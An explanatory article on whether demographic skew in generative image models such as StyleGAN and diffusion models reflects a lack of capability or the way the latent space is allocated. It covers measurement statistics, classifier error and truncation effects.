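# Whether bias in a generative model comes from its capabilities or from the organisation of its latent space

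## Latent codes, generators and skewed outputs

A generative model is a program trained on examples, such as images of faces, to produce new ones. Many of these models show some groups of people much more often than others. The model may be unable to make acceptable images of the rarer group, or it may be able to but do so for very few of its random inputs. The first problem calls for new training, while a better choice of inputs might fix the second.

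Counting outputs does not settle which explanation is right. Muñoz, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Bias in Face Generation Models*, sampled faces from five generators and used software to label them by gender, age and ethnicity. One generator, trained on celebrity photographs, produced no faces labelled as males aged 10 to 19. They concluded that it "was not able to generate" such faces, but a count cannot establish that. If none of 10,000 sampled images is of a certain kind, the usual 95% upper limit on the true rate is about 3 in 10,000, so the model may produce such images rarely or not at all.

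A model can also produce no images of a group that it is able to generate. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found Black people in 4% of one face generator's images under ordinary sampling, and in 0% of the same network's images after truncation, which restricts sampling to inputs near the centre of the latent space.

### From code to image

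The random input is a latent code, a vector of numbers z drawn from a fixed probability distribution called the prior. The prior is usually a standard Gaussian, which means each number comes independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The generator G is the trained network that computes an output G(z) from the code. To sample 10,000 images, we draw 10,000 codes from the prior and pass each through G. In a very large sample, a group's share of the images is close to the prior probability of the codes that produce it. A share near zero means that either no codes produce the group or the codes that do have a very low total probability.

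Three families of model fill in this scheme differently. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which trains the generator against a second network, the discriminator D. The discriminator receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the quantity

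V = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a training image and E stands for an average. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, given unlimited capacity, the optimum is a generator whose outputs follow the training distribution exactly. At that point D outputs one half everywhere, and each group appears as often as it does in the training data. Real training stops short of this, and they warned that G may collapse many codes onto the same output. A GAN also gives no formula for the probability of a particular image, and in its basic form it has no component that turns an image back into a code. Anyone who wants to know whether it can make a given face has to go looking for the code.

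The variational autoencoder does have such a component. In the version that Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, set out, an encoder maps each training image x to a small Gaussian cloud of codes, q(z|x), and a decoder, which plays the part of the generator, maps codes back to images. Training maximises, over all the training images,

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

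The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises any departure of the cloud from the prior. Every training image enters the sum, so a model that ignores a group is penalised for each of its members, though the total penalty is small if the group is small. A GAN's generator has no direct penalty of this kind, because training images affect it only through the discriminator.

When a diffusion model is trained, a fixed procedure mixes an image x₀ with Gaussian noise ε, giving x_t = √α_t·x₀ + √(1 − α_t)·ε, where α_t shrinks towards zero as t rises to a final step T, often 1,000. The network learns to estimate the noise in the mixture. To make a new image, the sampler draws pure noise x_T from a standard Gaussian and removes the estimated noise step by step.

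In the original method, the sampler also adds fresh noise during sampling, so x_T alone does not determine the image. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) describes runs that branch from a shared intermediate state. When they branched late, the images shared gender, hair colour and facial expression, so a face's gender can depend partly on noise added after the start. Because of this fresh noise, *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) describes the method as having no single latent space. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, removed the fresh noise without retraining the network. The image then depends only on x_T, so x_T can serve as the latent code.

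Such a code is as large as the image itself, so a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels needs 196,608 numbers. The celebrity-trained model in Muñoz and colleagues' study needed fewer numbers because it was a latent diffusion model, which works on a compressed version of the image. "Latent" in that name refers to the compressed image, but the latent code in the sense used here is still the starting noise.

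### StyleGAN's two latent spaces

Much of the later evidence concerns StyleGAN, a GAN designed to give more control over the image. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced it. Its latent code, z, has 512 numbers. An eight-layer mapping network, f, turns z into another vector of 512 numbers, w. A synthesis network with 18 layers then draws the picture at resolutions rising from 4 by 4 to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Each layer receives a copy of w, which a learned transformation converts into scales and offsets for that layer's features.

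The synthesis network starts from the same constant for every image, so pose, identity and general appearance have to come through w. Each layer also receives its own random noise, but Karras and colleagues found that the noise changes only incidental detail, such as the exact placement of hairs.

The prior applies only to z, and the mapping network determines the distribution of w. Karras and colleagues point out that the space of w, called W, may therefore contain regions that no z reaches and that the synthesis network renders badly. An extension, which *StylePrompter* (2023) and other work on image editing call W+, lets the 18 copies of w differ, raising the number of adjustable values from 512 to 9,216. Training includes some images generated with one w for the early layers and another for the later ones, but it never uses 18 unrelated vectors.

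The claim "StyleGAN can produce this face" is therefore ambiguous. It can mean that some z yields the face, so ordinary sampling could produce it, or only that adjusting 18 separate vectors yields it, in which case there may be no such z. This matters for *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), the photo-sharpening method at the centre of a 2020 dispute over faces turned white, because it lets the 18 vectors differ slightly.

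### Where Gaussian codes lie

In a latent space of many dimensions, almost no codes lie near the origin, even though the Gaussian density is highest there. The squared length of a code with d numbers is a sum of d squares, each with mean 1 and variance 2, so it has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). *Optimal transport maps for distribution preserving operations on latent spaces* (2017) notes that the mean grows in proportion to d but the spread only in proportion to √d. The length itself is therefore close to √d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 however large d is.

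A StyleGAN latent code has 512 numbers, so √d is 22.6, and about 99.7% of Gaussian codes have lengths between 20.5 and 24.7. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports numerical checks of the same rule in spaces of 50 to 1,000 dimensions.

In d dimensions, the probability of drawing a code at about distance r from the origin is the density there times the volume of a thin shell at that distance. The density falls as exp(−r²/2), while the volume grows as r^(d−1), so their product peaks at r = √(d − 1). For d = 512, the density at the origin is roughly 10^111 times the density at this radius, but the chance of drawing a code within half this radius is below 10^−70 because that region has almost no volume by comparison.

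Moving codes by hand or by algorithm can take them outside the region that sampling normally reaches. The midpoint between two random codes has a length of about √(d/2), or 16 instead of 22.6 for d = 512, so a straight line between them passes through a region that sampling almost never reaches. A search that rewards high prior density moves codes even further from the typical length because, as Menon and colleagues observed, the reward draws them towards the origin. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems* (2021) stresses that the right length does not make a code typical. A vector with one entry of 22.6 and 511 zeros has the right length, but random sampling would almost never produce anything like it.

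StyleGAN normalises the latent code z before the mapping network uses it, so only the code's direction matters. Its predecessor, described in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017), likewise took its codes from the surface of a 512-dimensional sphere.

### Skew and its measurement

Skew is the difference between a group's share in the outputs and its share in a stated reference. FFHQ is a set of 70,000 faces that Karras and colleagues collected from Flickr, "inheriting all the biases of that website" in their words. Maluleke and colleagues showed 1,000 of these photographs to crowd workers, who labelled 69% of the faces white, 4% Black and 27% neither. A later version of StyleGAN, trained on FFHQ and sampled in the ordinary way, kept close to those shares. It therefore has almost no skew relative to its training data, but it falls 29 percentage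 points short on Black faces if the reference is equal shares for the three categories. Maluleke and colleagues note that FFHQ itself has too few Black faces relative to the world population.

The choice of reference can reverse the direction of the measured bias. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) use equal shares as the reference, by which a generator with 64.2% female faces leans 14 points towards women. But when they compared two GANs with the training set over a longer list of attributes, the GANs were less lopsided than the data. The training data are the natural reference for judging whether a model falls short of what its training contained, though someone worried about how a product depicts people may reasonably prefer another. In text-to-image models, the share of women also depends on the prompt. Teo and colleagues found 54.8%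 women for "a photo with the face of a person" and 18.6% when "an individual" replaced "a person".

All of these figures rest on human labels, which can record only how a face looks to the labeller. Maluleke and colleagues therefore speak of perceived race. Their workers agreed with the existing labels of a public face dataset only 76% of the time. Agreement was highest on the distinction between Black and white, so the researchers merged seven categories into three. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) describes another remedy, discarding photographs on which fewer than two thirds of the raters agreed. This makes the labels more consistent but excludes the people whom the categories fit worst.

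Different category schemes can give quite different numbers for similar models. Salminen and colleagues, as quoted by Menon and colleagues, found that Black faces made up 10.1% of StyleGAN's output, while Maluleke and colleagues found 4% for its successor. Some of the gap may be real, since the networks differ, but the category schemes differ too.

Classifiers make it possible to label many more images, and they bring errors of their own. Let p be the true share of a group, a₀ the probability that the classifier recognises a member, and a₁ the probability that it correctly rejects a non-member. Teo and colleagues show that the measured share is then, on average,

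p·a₀ + (1 − p)(1 − a₁).

To test this they had people label about 9,000 images from a StyleGAN2 generator, which is where the 64.2% comes from. Their weakest classifier put the female share at 53.2%. Even one with 97% accuracy was off by about 5% of the true value. Solving the formula for p gives a correction,

p = (measured share − (1 − a₁)) / (a₀ + a₁ − 1),

which brought the weakest classifier's figure up to 63.6%.

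Rare groups are harder to measure, and they are the ones at issue here. Suppose the true share is 4%, and a classifier recognises 84% of the group's members but wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to it. The measured share is then 8.2%, about double the true share, and most of the faces counted are mistakes. If the true share were zero, the measured share would still be 5%. The correction works only if the error rates are accurate. If someone used a false-alarm rate of 8% instead of 5%, the corrected share would drop from 4% to about 0.2%, and a group that the model does produce would seem nearly absent. Teo and colleagues measured their error rates on real photographs and found that these carried over well to generated ones, but they tested groups that made up a large part of the output.

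The same doubt applies to the missing teenage boys. The software that Muñoz and colleagues used classed every face in the 10 to 19 bracket as female. If it tends to misclassify boys as girls or overestimate their ages, it could have counted no teenage boys even if the sample included some.

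## What a model can produce, how often it does, and how easily a search finds it

Even if every label were correct, a group's share of the outputs would not show whether the model can make good images of that group. We also need to know what the generator produces from unusual codes, how good those outputs are, and what happens when someone searches for a code instead of drawing one at random. We use the terms range, capability, latent volume and reachability to distinguish these properties.

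### Range and capability

The range of a generator is the set of all outputs it can produce from any latent code, however improbable the code. Bora, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*, used the range to recover images from a small number of measurements. The range depends only on the generator G, so changing the prior over the same latent space changes how often outputs appear but not the range.

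Their method adjusts a code by gradient descent until the output agrees with the measurements. For a common type of network, and given enough random measurements, they proved that the result G(ẑ) very probably satisfies

‖G(ẑ) − x*‖ ≤ 6·min‖G(z) − x*‖ + 3‖η‖ + 2ε,

where x* is the true image and the minimum runs over all codes z. The minimum is the distance from the true image to the nearest image in the range. The noise in the measurements is η, and ε is the amount by which the search fell short of the best possible fit. A bad reconstruction of someone's face can therefore mean that the generator has no such face in its range, or that the search missed a good code. If the output fits the measurements closely, ε must be small. If it fits them badly, both causes remain possible.

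Capability here covers only outputs of acceptable quality from codes in the typical region, where nearly all codes drawn from the prior fall. Both "acceptable" and "nearly all" need a stated cut-off. The model's full range is too broad a standard because it includes outputs from codes that ordinary sampling would almost never draw, and Menon and colleagues point out that such codes do not necessarily give realistic images.

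A generator may have a capability that it rarely shows. Suppose that a code has 512 numbers and the generator gives good images of group B whenever the first number exceeds 3.09. Only 0.1% of outputs belong to B, but they are well within the model's capability, since the codes behind them are quite ordinary. These codes have an average length of about 22.8, against 22.6 for all codes, and about 40% of random codes contain at least one number above 3.09.

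### Latent volume

Let B now stand for the set of outputs that belong to the group. Its latent volume is the prior's probability of all codes z whose output G(z) belongs to B:

share of B = P(G(z) ∈ B) = μ(G⁻¹(B)).

Here μ is the prior and G⁻¹(B) is the set of codes that lead to B, which we call B's region. The resulting distribution of outputs is the push-forward of μ. In *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, Salmona and colleagues (2022) classify GANs and variational autoencoders as push-forward models. Diffusion models that add fresh noise at every step also fit the formula if we treat all the noise in a run as one long code. For a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels and 1,000 steps, that code contains about 197 million numbers.

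In plain sampling, then, a group's long-run frequency is its latent volume, by definition. The claim that a model shows few Black faces because few of its codes lead to them is therefore true but circular. Menon and colleagues took the high frequency of white faces in StyleGAN's samples only as a sign that "more of the prior density may be dedicated to white faces". If the labels are right, more of the density is dedicated to them, but we still do not know why training gave the majority such a large share.

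Besides a region's volume, the organisation of the latent space includes where the region lies and whether it forms one piece or many. These facts help to predict what will happen under a different sampling rule or a search. When a group appears too rarely, the factual questions are whether its region is empty, small, full of poor images, or hard for a search to enter.

An empty region is easier to distinguish from a small one in theory than in practice. A Gaussian prior gives some probability to every ball of codes, however far from the centre. If G is continuous, and B contains one of its outputs and every sufficiently similar image, then all the codes in some small ball around that output's code produce images in B. The volume of B is therefore above zero, but it could be one in a million or one in 10^60.

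The exact volume of B also depends on where a labeller draws the edge of the group, because a continuous generator cannot jump from one kind of face to another. Suppose that moving a code by a distance δ changes the output by at most Lδ, and that 90% of outputs fall outside B. A theorem of Salmona and colleagues then implies that at least 1.6% of all outputs, or about a sixth of the group, belong to B but lie within 0.1L of an image outside it. If L is small, these images look much like nearby images outside B, so two careful labellers could report different volumes for the same generator.

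For a text-to-image model, we hold the prompt fixed and take the probability over the noise. In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) built a fairness criterion on this kind of share, with a minimum v for each group. The criterion needs no outside classifier. It compares a model's images for "nurse" with its images for "woman nurse", and requires the total variation distance between the two distributions to be at most 1 − v. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of images. If 30% of the "nurse" images show women, and those images are distributed just like the ones for "woman nurse", the distance is 0.7 and the model meets a minimum of 30%.

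### A latent code with one number

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a generator takes a code z, a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and produces B whenever z exceeds 1.2816. A B-free generator gives the same outputs for z up to 1.2816 but never produces B above it.

| Codes in use | Share of B, original generator | Share of B, B-free generator |
|---|---|---|
| All codes from the prior | 10% | 0% |
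| Only codes from −1.5 to 1.5 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Only codes from −1 to 1 | 0% | 0% |
| All codes, each multiplied by 0.5 | 0.5% | 0% |

Codes between −1.5 and 1.5 have 86.6% of the prior probability, and those between 1.2816 and 1.5, which produce B, have 3.3%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the 3.8%. The generator's weights are the same in every row.

The two generators give identical outputs for codes from −1 to 1, so you could not distinguish them even with a million samples in that range. If all codes are used, 29 samples are enough for a 95% chance that the original generator produces B at least once.

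Multiplying the codes resembles StyleGAN's truncation, which pulls each vector w towards the average w. Suppose B initially makes up 4% of outputs, as Black faces did in the samples that Maluleke and colleagues studied. The boundary is then at 1.75, and halving every code reduces B to about one output in 4,300. A sample of 1,000 would probably contain none, which matches the 0% that they found after truncation in samples of about that size.

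Truncation does not always favour white faces. When Maluleke and colleagues trained a generator on a set of 80% Black and 20% white faces, stronger truncation increased the share of Black faces in the outputs. In the one-number example, this is like placing B in the middle of the line instead of in the tail.

### What zero sightings rule out

If B has a true frequency of π, the chance that n independent samples contain no member of B is (1 − π)^n. The usual upper limit is the value of π at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − π)^n = 0.05 gives

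π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. For 20 samples the exact limit is 13.9% and the shortcut gives 15%. By 1,000 samples the two agree at 0.3%. Bringing the limit down to one in a million takes about 3 million samples without a single sighting, and no finite number brings it down to zero.

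*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess such trials, advises them to ask how thorough the methods of detection were. For a generator, the equivalent question is how well the labeller recognises the group being counted. If a classifier recognises 84% of a group's members, the limit on the true share rises from 3/n to about 3.6/n. If it recognises none of them, as may have happened with the teenage boys in the study by Muñoz and colleagues, there is no limit. The limit also applies only to the range of codes sampled, so ten thousand images from codes between −1 and 1 give no information about codes above 1.

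Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, ran into the same restriction from another direction. They borrowed from control theory the idea of a reachable set, which contains every output that some input leads to. This is a matter of existence, like the range. But nobody can try every prompt, so their method samples prompts at random and treats any outcome with a probability below a chosen p as negligible. To catch every other outcome with confidence 1 − δ, when there are N kinds of outcome, it needs at least

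log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

samples, and never fewer than N. With one kind of outcome and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 3/p, which is the rule of three turned round. With two kinds and p = 1%, it comes to 368 samples. An outcome that never turns up may therefore be merely rare under the chosen prompts, and Cheng and colleagues say plainly that their guarantees do not carry over to a different distribution of inputs.

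### Reachability

Reachability is how often a specified search procedure, run from specified starting points, ends at an output in B. It is therefore a frequency, unlike the reachable set in control theory.

How easily a search finds B can differ from B's latent volume. In the one-number generator, a search might follow the slope of some loss downhill in small steps. If the loss has one valley inside B and another outside it, with a single ridge between them, the search ends in B exactly when it starts above the ridge. With the ridge at 0.5, this happens in 30.9% of random starts. With the ridge at 2, it happens in only 2.3%, and searches that start inside B, between 1.2816 and 2, move out of it. The latent volume of B is 10% in both cases.

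A search can also find outputs that truncated sampling excludes. If the starting codes all lie between −1 and 1, none of them gives B, but with the ridge at 0.5, the search ends in B from 22% of these starts.

A search's chance of success also depends heavily on the number of attempts. With five independent random starts, the chance of ending in B at least once is 84% when the ridge is at 0.5, but only 11% when it is at 2. With 100 starts, the chance with the ridge at 2 rises to 90%. A success rate is hard to interpret unless we know the number of attempts, the starting points and the rule for each step.

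Menon and colleagues reported how often PULSE succeeded on photographs of people from different racial groups. They counted a run as a success if it found an image that shrank to the given thumbnail, whatever the face looked like, so the success rates do not measure how often the search ended at a face of the same racial group as the person photographed.

People who rewrite a prompt until they like the picture are also searching, though not very efficiently. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) splits a user's shortfall into two parts. The producibility gap is the difference between the best conceivable output and the best the model can produce. The steerability gap is the difference between the model's best output and what the user gets.

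To measure steerability alone, researchers generated an image with a model and asked people to reproduce it by prompting the same model. The model had already made the target, so the producibility gap was zero. Participants had five attempts at each of 554 targets across ten text-to-image models. Raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory and judged the fifth attempt closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Copying a particular picture is much harder than getting any acceptable picture of, for example, a woman engineer, so the 60% figure can't be applied to prompts for pictures of a social group. Still, the result suggests that a few failed prompts are weak evidence that a model lacks a capability.

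Cheng and colleagues found something similar in language models. They asked three small models for stories at a requested level of formality, after checking by hand that some input could produce the requested levels. With plain requests and up to five rounds of feedback, none of the models reached every level on the scale from at least 90% of the opening prompts. When the first request included five examples, two of the three did.

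### A group that appears only at low quality

Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. Suppose 4% of a generator's images show recognisable members of B, matching their share of the training data, but always with smeared features. The range contains B and B's latent volume is 4%, so counting images would reveal no skew relative to the training data. But if all of these images fall below the standard of quality, good images of B are outside the model's capability, and choosing other codes from the typical region will not help.

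Whether B counts as within the model's capability depends heavily on the quality standard. Suppose half of all other images pass the standard, but only one in fifty images of B does. Acceptable images of B then make up 0.08% of all outputs and about 0.17% of the acceptable ones, so B is within the model's capability but has a very small volume. A slightly stricter standard could leave no acceptable images of B. Reporting a group's volume at several levels of quality is therefore safer than choosing one level and calling the group present or absent. Kuchlous and colleagues likewise treat lower quality for one group as a harm distinct from a low share.

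Real data on this are suggestive but hard to interpret. Maluleke and colleagues trained generators on 80%, 50% and 20% white faces, with Black faces making up the rest, and had workers compare the generated faces in pairs. Among the ten best-ranked white faces, 71% came from the mostly white generator and none from the mostly Black one, after adjusting for how many white faces each generator made. For Black faces, the mostly Black generator supplied 49% of the top ten and the mostly white one 28%. But ten images is a very small sample, and the differences nearly vanished among the top 500.

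When shown real photographs, the judges preferred white faces to Black ones 55.2% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. Part of any apparent gap in the quality of generated faces may therefore come from the judges, or from poorer photographs of Black people in the dataset.

### A combination that training never included

The other difficult case is a combination of traits that is missing from the training data, although each trait is there. If the model never produces the combination, that isn't mode dropping, because the training data contained no such mode. If it does produce the combination, even rarely, the skew relative to the training data is positive, because the combination's share of that data was zero.

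Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied this case with small diffusion models. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, each paired with a vector that specified size and colour, and then asked for small blue circles. Some of the five training runs produced these almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, while others failed. But when the researchers strengthened the signal for "blue" inside the network, or supplied a more intense blue value than usual, all five runs produced small blue circles from about 6,000 steps on, though neither method worked earlier than that.

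They repeated the test on celebrity photographs, leaving out women with hats. Over 2 million training steps, ordinary requests for a woman with a hat mostly produced women without hats. Changing the network's internal representation did produce women with hats, and accuracy rose clearly at around 500,000 steps.

Park and colleagues conclude that the model had the capability but did not show it under ordinary prompting, and they compare it to a bilingual person who normally speaks only one of their languages. Their definition of capability deliberately allows any method of getting the output, so it is wider than the one used here, which counts only codes in the typical region. Under the narrower definition, extended to prompts, the ordinary requests had not shown that the model was capable of producing women with hats, because the successful method used internal values that those requests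 did not supply. The same issue arises with searches that adjust StyleGAN's 18 vectors separately. In the experiment with circles, a classifier scored size and colour separately, so high accuracy meant that both traits were present, not necessarily that the picture was good.

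## Why some outputs get little room in the latent space

Groups with a small latent volume usually had a small share of the training data. In theory, a fully trained GAN generates each group in proportion to its training share, and real networks come fairly close. Maluleke and colleagues trained three generators on different mixes of Black and white faces, and workers labelled 1,000 faces from each. Every training share fell within the margin of error around the group's share of the generated faces. For a group with a 20% share, that margin is about 2.5 percentage points either way, so its share could have fallen to 18% without being detected.

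Matching the shares of two broad categories is easier than reproducing a distribution in detail. In *Bias and Generalization in Deep Generative Models*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2018) tested the harder task with synthetic pictures whose contents they controlled. When every training picture contained exactly six coloured dots, their GAN produced pictures with four to nine dots, centred on six but leaning slightly towards too many. More data would probably not have helped, since the training sets already held between 100,000 and a million pictures. Variational autoencoders behaved in much the same way.

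Zhao and colleagues then trained models on discs with a controlled proportion of red. When the training discs were 30% or 90% red, the model's outputs formed two separate clusters, one around each value. When the training discs were 30% or 40% red, the outputs formed a single cluster that peaked at 35%, a value that never occurred in training.

Spreading does not by itself favour the majority. If a rare kind makes up 5% of the training data and a common kind makes up the other 95%, and each loses a tenth of its outputs to the other, the rare kind ends up with 14% of the outputs. Merging could be worse for the rare kind, because its outputs may become more like those of a common neighbour.

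### How far outputs depart from the training shares

In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examine how much remains to be explained once we know how common each attribute is in the training data. They trained diffusion models and a GAN called BigGAN without prompts or labels. They used CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, and DeepFashion, a set of clothing pictures. They then used the same classifier to label 10,000 generated images and a set of real images held back from training. The shift for an attribute is the absolute difference between its measured shares in the generated and real images.

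For clear-cut attributes of the celebrity photographs, such as gender, glasses and hats, the average shift in a large diffusion model was only 0.71 percentage points. For attributes that come in degrees, such as smiling, youth or a big nose, it was 3.25 points. For clothing, the average shift was 0.98 points for clear-cut attributes and 4.73 for those that come in degrees. All these averages are larger than chance alone would produce, which is at most about 0.4 points in samples of 10,000.

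Classifier error could explain part of them, but only error of a particular kind. By Teo and colleagues' formula, if the classifier's two accuracy rates, a₀ for members of a group and a₁ for non-members, are the same for real and generated images, then

measured shift = (a₀ + a₁ − 1) × true shift.

The factor in brackets is at most 1, so a classifier with the same error rates on real and generated images understates the shift. A classifier can create a shift where none exists only if its error rates differ between the two sets.

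Zhang and colleagues show how easily this can happen. A classifier gives each image a score and reports the attribute as present if the score is above a boundary. Suppose generated images score 0.1 standard deviations higher than real ones. If the scores form one bell curve centred on the boundary, as might roughly be the case for smiling, the measured share rises by 4 points. If they form two bell curves, each centred three standard deviations from the boundary, it rises by only about 0.05 points. The attributes with large shifts were those for which many images scored close to the boundary.

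A higher score may mean that the generated people smile a little more, or that something else about generated images affects the classifier. This experiment can't separate the two, so the fraction of the 3.25 points that is error is unknown. The figure for clear-cut attributes is small, and it is the better guide to shifts in group shares.

An average shift of 0.71 percentage points would barely affect a group that makes up 40% of the data, but it could remove most of a group that makes up 1%. The average also ignores direction, so we can't tell from it whether rare attributes tend to become rarer. BigGAN and a smaller diffusion model both had larger shifts than the large diffusion model, although BigGAN scored about as well as the large model on image quality.

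### Combinations missing from the training data

A combination of traits can have little or no latent volume even when each trait is common. Karras and colleagues explain this with the example of masculinity and hair length in a training set that contains no long-haired men. If two independent directions in the latent space controlled these traits, random codes would often combine high masculinity with long hair. The generator would then draw long-haired men, and the discriminator would learn to reject them. Training therefore has to warp the mapping from codes to traits until no codes produce the missing combination.

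A simplified example shows how this warping works. Suppose masculinity and hair length each run from 0 to 1, and the training images fill this square evenly except for the quarter where both traits exceed 0.5. The generator receives two independent random numbers, u and v, each uniform between 0 and 1. If u set masculinity and v set hair length directly, a quarter of all samples would land in the empty corner. To match the data, the generator must map two thirds of the values of u to feminine faces and one third to masculine ones, and squeeze the whole range of v into the shorter half of hair lengths whenever the face is masculine. The same step in v then changes a man's hair half as much as a woman's. Under this rule, hair length would jump at the border between feminine and masculine faces, so a smooth generator has to bend the directions gradually instead.

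The distribution of StyleGAN's intermediate vector w is not fixed in advance, so the mapping network can undo much of the warping. Masculinity and hair length can again be straight, independent directions in W, and the missing combination becomes a corner of W that no z maps to.

Karras and colleagues did not test this on a real missing combination, but they measured how tangled the two spaces were. They generated 200,000 faces and kept the half that their classifiers labelled most confidently. For each of 40 attributes, they then checked how well a flat boundary in the latent space separated faces with the attribute from faces without it. A score of 1 would mean perfect separation, and higher scores are worse. An older generator design scored 10.8 in z. Adding an eight-layer mapping network in front of it raised the score in z to 170.3, but the score in w was 6.5 and the images improved.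 These results fit the idea that having to follow a fixed distribution makes z tangled, and that w can stay simpler without that constraint.

In practice, generators sometimes produce combinations that were missing from their training data. Zhao and colleagues trained models on discs with different combinations of size, position and colour. With 10 or 20 combinations in the training set, the models produced almost nothing else. With around 100, they produced many new combinations as well as nearly all the old ones. Changing the network's size from 3 million to 24 million parameters made almost no difference, and neither did halving or doubling the number of training pictures.

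New combinations take latent volume from the combinations in the training data, as one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments shows. They trained a GAN on scenes with two objects, using nine pairs of shapes and nine pairs of colours. In the training data, a cone and a cylinder appeared together in only two of the nine colour pairs. The trained model generated this pair of shapes in all nine colour pairs almost evenly, yet the pair's total share of the outputs stayed about the same. Each of the two original colourings must therefore have lost more than three quarters of its share. This skew would not be visible if we counted only shapes.

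### Borders between separate clusters

A continuous generator also has to spend some codes on the gaps between groups. If the training images form separate clusters, the codes along the border between two regions give outputs that belong to neither cluster. Issenhuth, Tanielian and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling the Latent Space Geometry of Push-Forward Generative Models*, worked out how much this costs. Let D be the smallest distance between two cluster centres, and let L be the largest factor by which the generator stretches distances. The border strip then has a width of about ε = D/L. For m clusters of equal size, with m at most one more than the number of latent dimensions and L large enough, the share of outputs that look like real data is at most

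1 − ε·√(ln m)·e^(−3/2).

With ten clusters and ε = 0.1, at least 3.4% of outputs fall in the gaps. A steeper generator, with a larger L, has narrower borders and maps fewer codes into the gaps.

The best way to divide the latent space among equal clusters is to make the borders flat and have them meet at the origin, like the blades of a propeller. Issenhuth and colleagues found signs of this layout in trained GANs. Using only the latent code, a linear classifier predicted with 90% accuracy which handwritten digit a GAN would draw. For photographs of ten kinds of object and animal, the accuracy was 65% to 71%. When they trained GANs of increasing width on those photographs, the networks with the most linear layouts produced the fewest outputs unlike real data.

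Borders take up a larger share of a small region than of a large one. Suppose a flat border separates two groups, and codes within 0.1 of it give poor or ambiguous images. A group with half of the latent volume loses 8% of its region to this strip, but a group with 4% loses about 20%. These are minimum losses, because a flat border is the shortest possible for a given volume. A small group scattered over several patches loses more. This calculation assumes that the strip is equally wide on both sides of the border, which may not hold for a trained generator.

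If the clusters are far apart, the generator may omit one, which removes the need for a border between them. Salmona and colleagues trained models on single numbers drawn from two equally likely bell curves, centred on −10 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 1. To reproduce this distribution exactly, a generator would have to stretch some part of the latent space by a factor of at least 5 × 10²¹. Their variational autoencoder produced values in the gap between the curves. Their GAN avoided the gap but lost parts of the distribution. When they limited the GAN's stretch factor to 1, a common way to stabilise training, it reproduced only one of the bell curves. Later attempts to reconstruct particular images provide evidence that image generators also omit clusters, a problem known as mode dropping.

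Diffusion models handled the gap well, but they can get the sizes of the groups wrong. Salmona and colleagues trained one on noisy copies of two pictures, a 3 and a 7, in equal numbers. It reproduced both kinds clearly but not in equal proportions. A likely reason is that the network learns only the gradient of the log density. Near a well-separated group that makes up a fraction λ of the data, the log density is approximately

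log λ + log p(x),

where p is the density within that group. The term log λ is constant, so it vanishes from the gradient. The network can learn the relative sizes of the groups only from very noisy images, in which the groups overlap.

It is unclear how much of this applies to people. Handwritten digits form fairly distinct clusters, but faces vary gradually in skin tone, age and most other traits. Salmona and colleagues suggest that GANs may do well on celebrity photographs because these have no well-separated clusters. Even with clearer categories, the effect on each category's share of the outputs can be modest. When Issenhuth and colleagues trained GANs on ten equally common kinds of object and animal, each kind made up between 8.3% and 11.9% of the outputs.

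### What the discriminator rewards

A GAN's generator learns about the training images only through the discriminator, so any quirks of the discriminator might influence the outputs. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* reports a test in which the discriminator from StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN, scored the photographs in FFHQ, its training set, on how real they looked. Of the 100 photographs with the highest scores, 74% showed white people and none showed Black people. Black people were the largest group among the 100 with the lowest scores.

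The frequency of different images in the training set does not fully explain these scores. Scores rose steadily with brightness, although very bright photographs were uncommon in FFHQ. Photographs of people with pink hair were also rare but often scored highly. The researchers then tested 1,043 faces from an image search. Long hair lowered men's scores in all three racial categories studied, and long-haired Black men had the lowest scores of any group.

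The paper concludes that a biased discriminator will produce a biased generator. But a low score for real photographs of a group doesn't tell us that the generator produces too few members of that group. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that, for a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image x the value

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)),

where p_data is the density of the training data and p_gen that of the generator's outputs. By this formula, a low score means that the generator produces such images too often. Real discriminators are not optimal, so this reading may be wrong as well. The generator responds to how the score changes when its own images change slightly, and scores of real photographs do not measure that.

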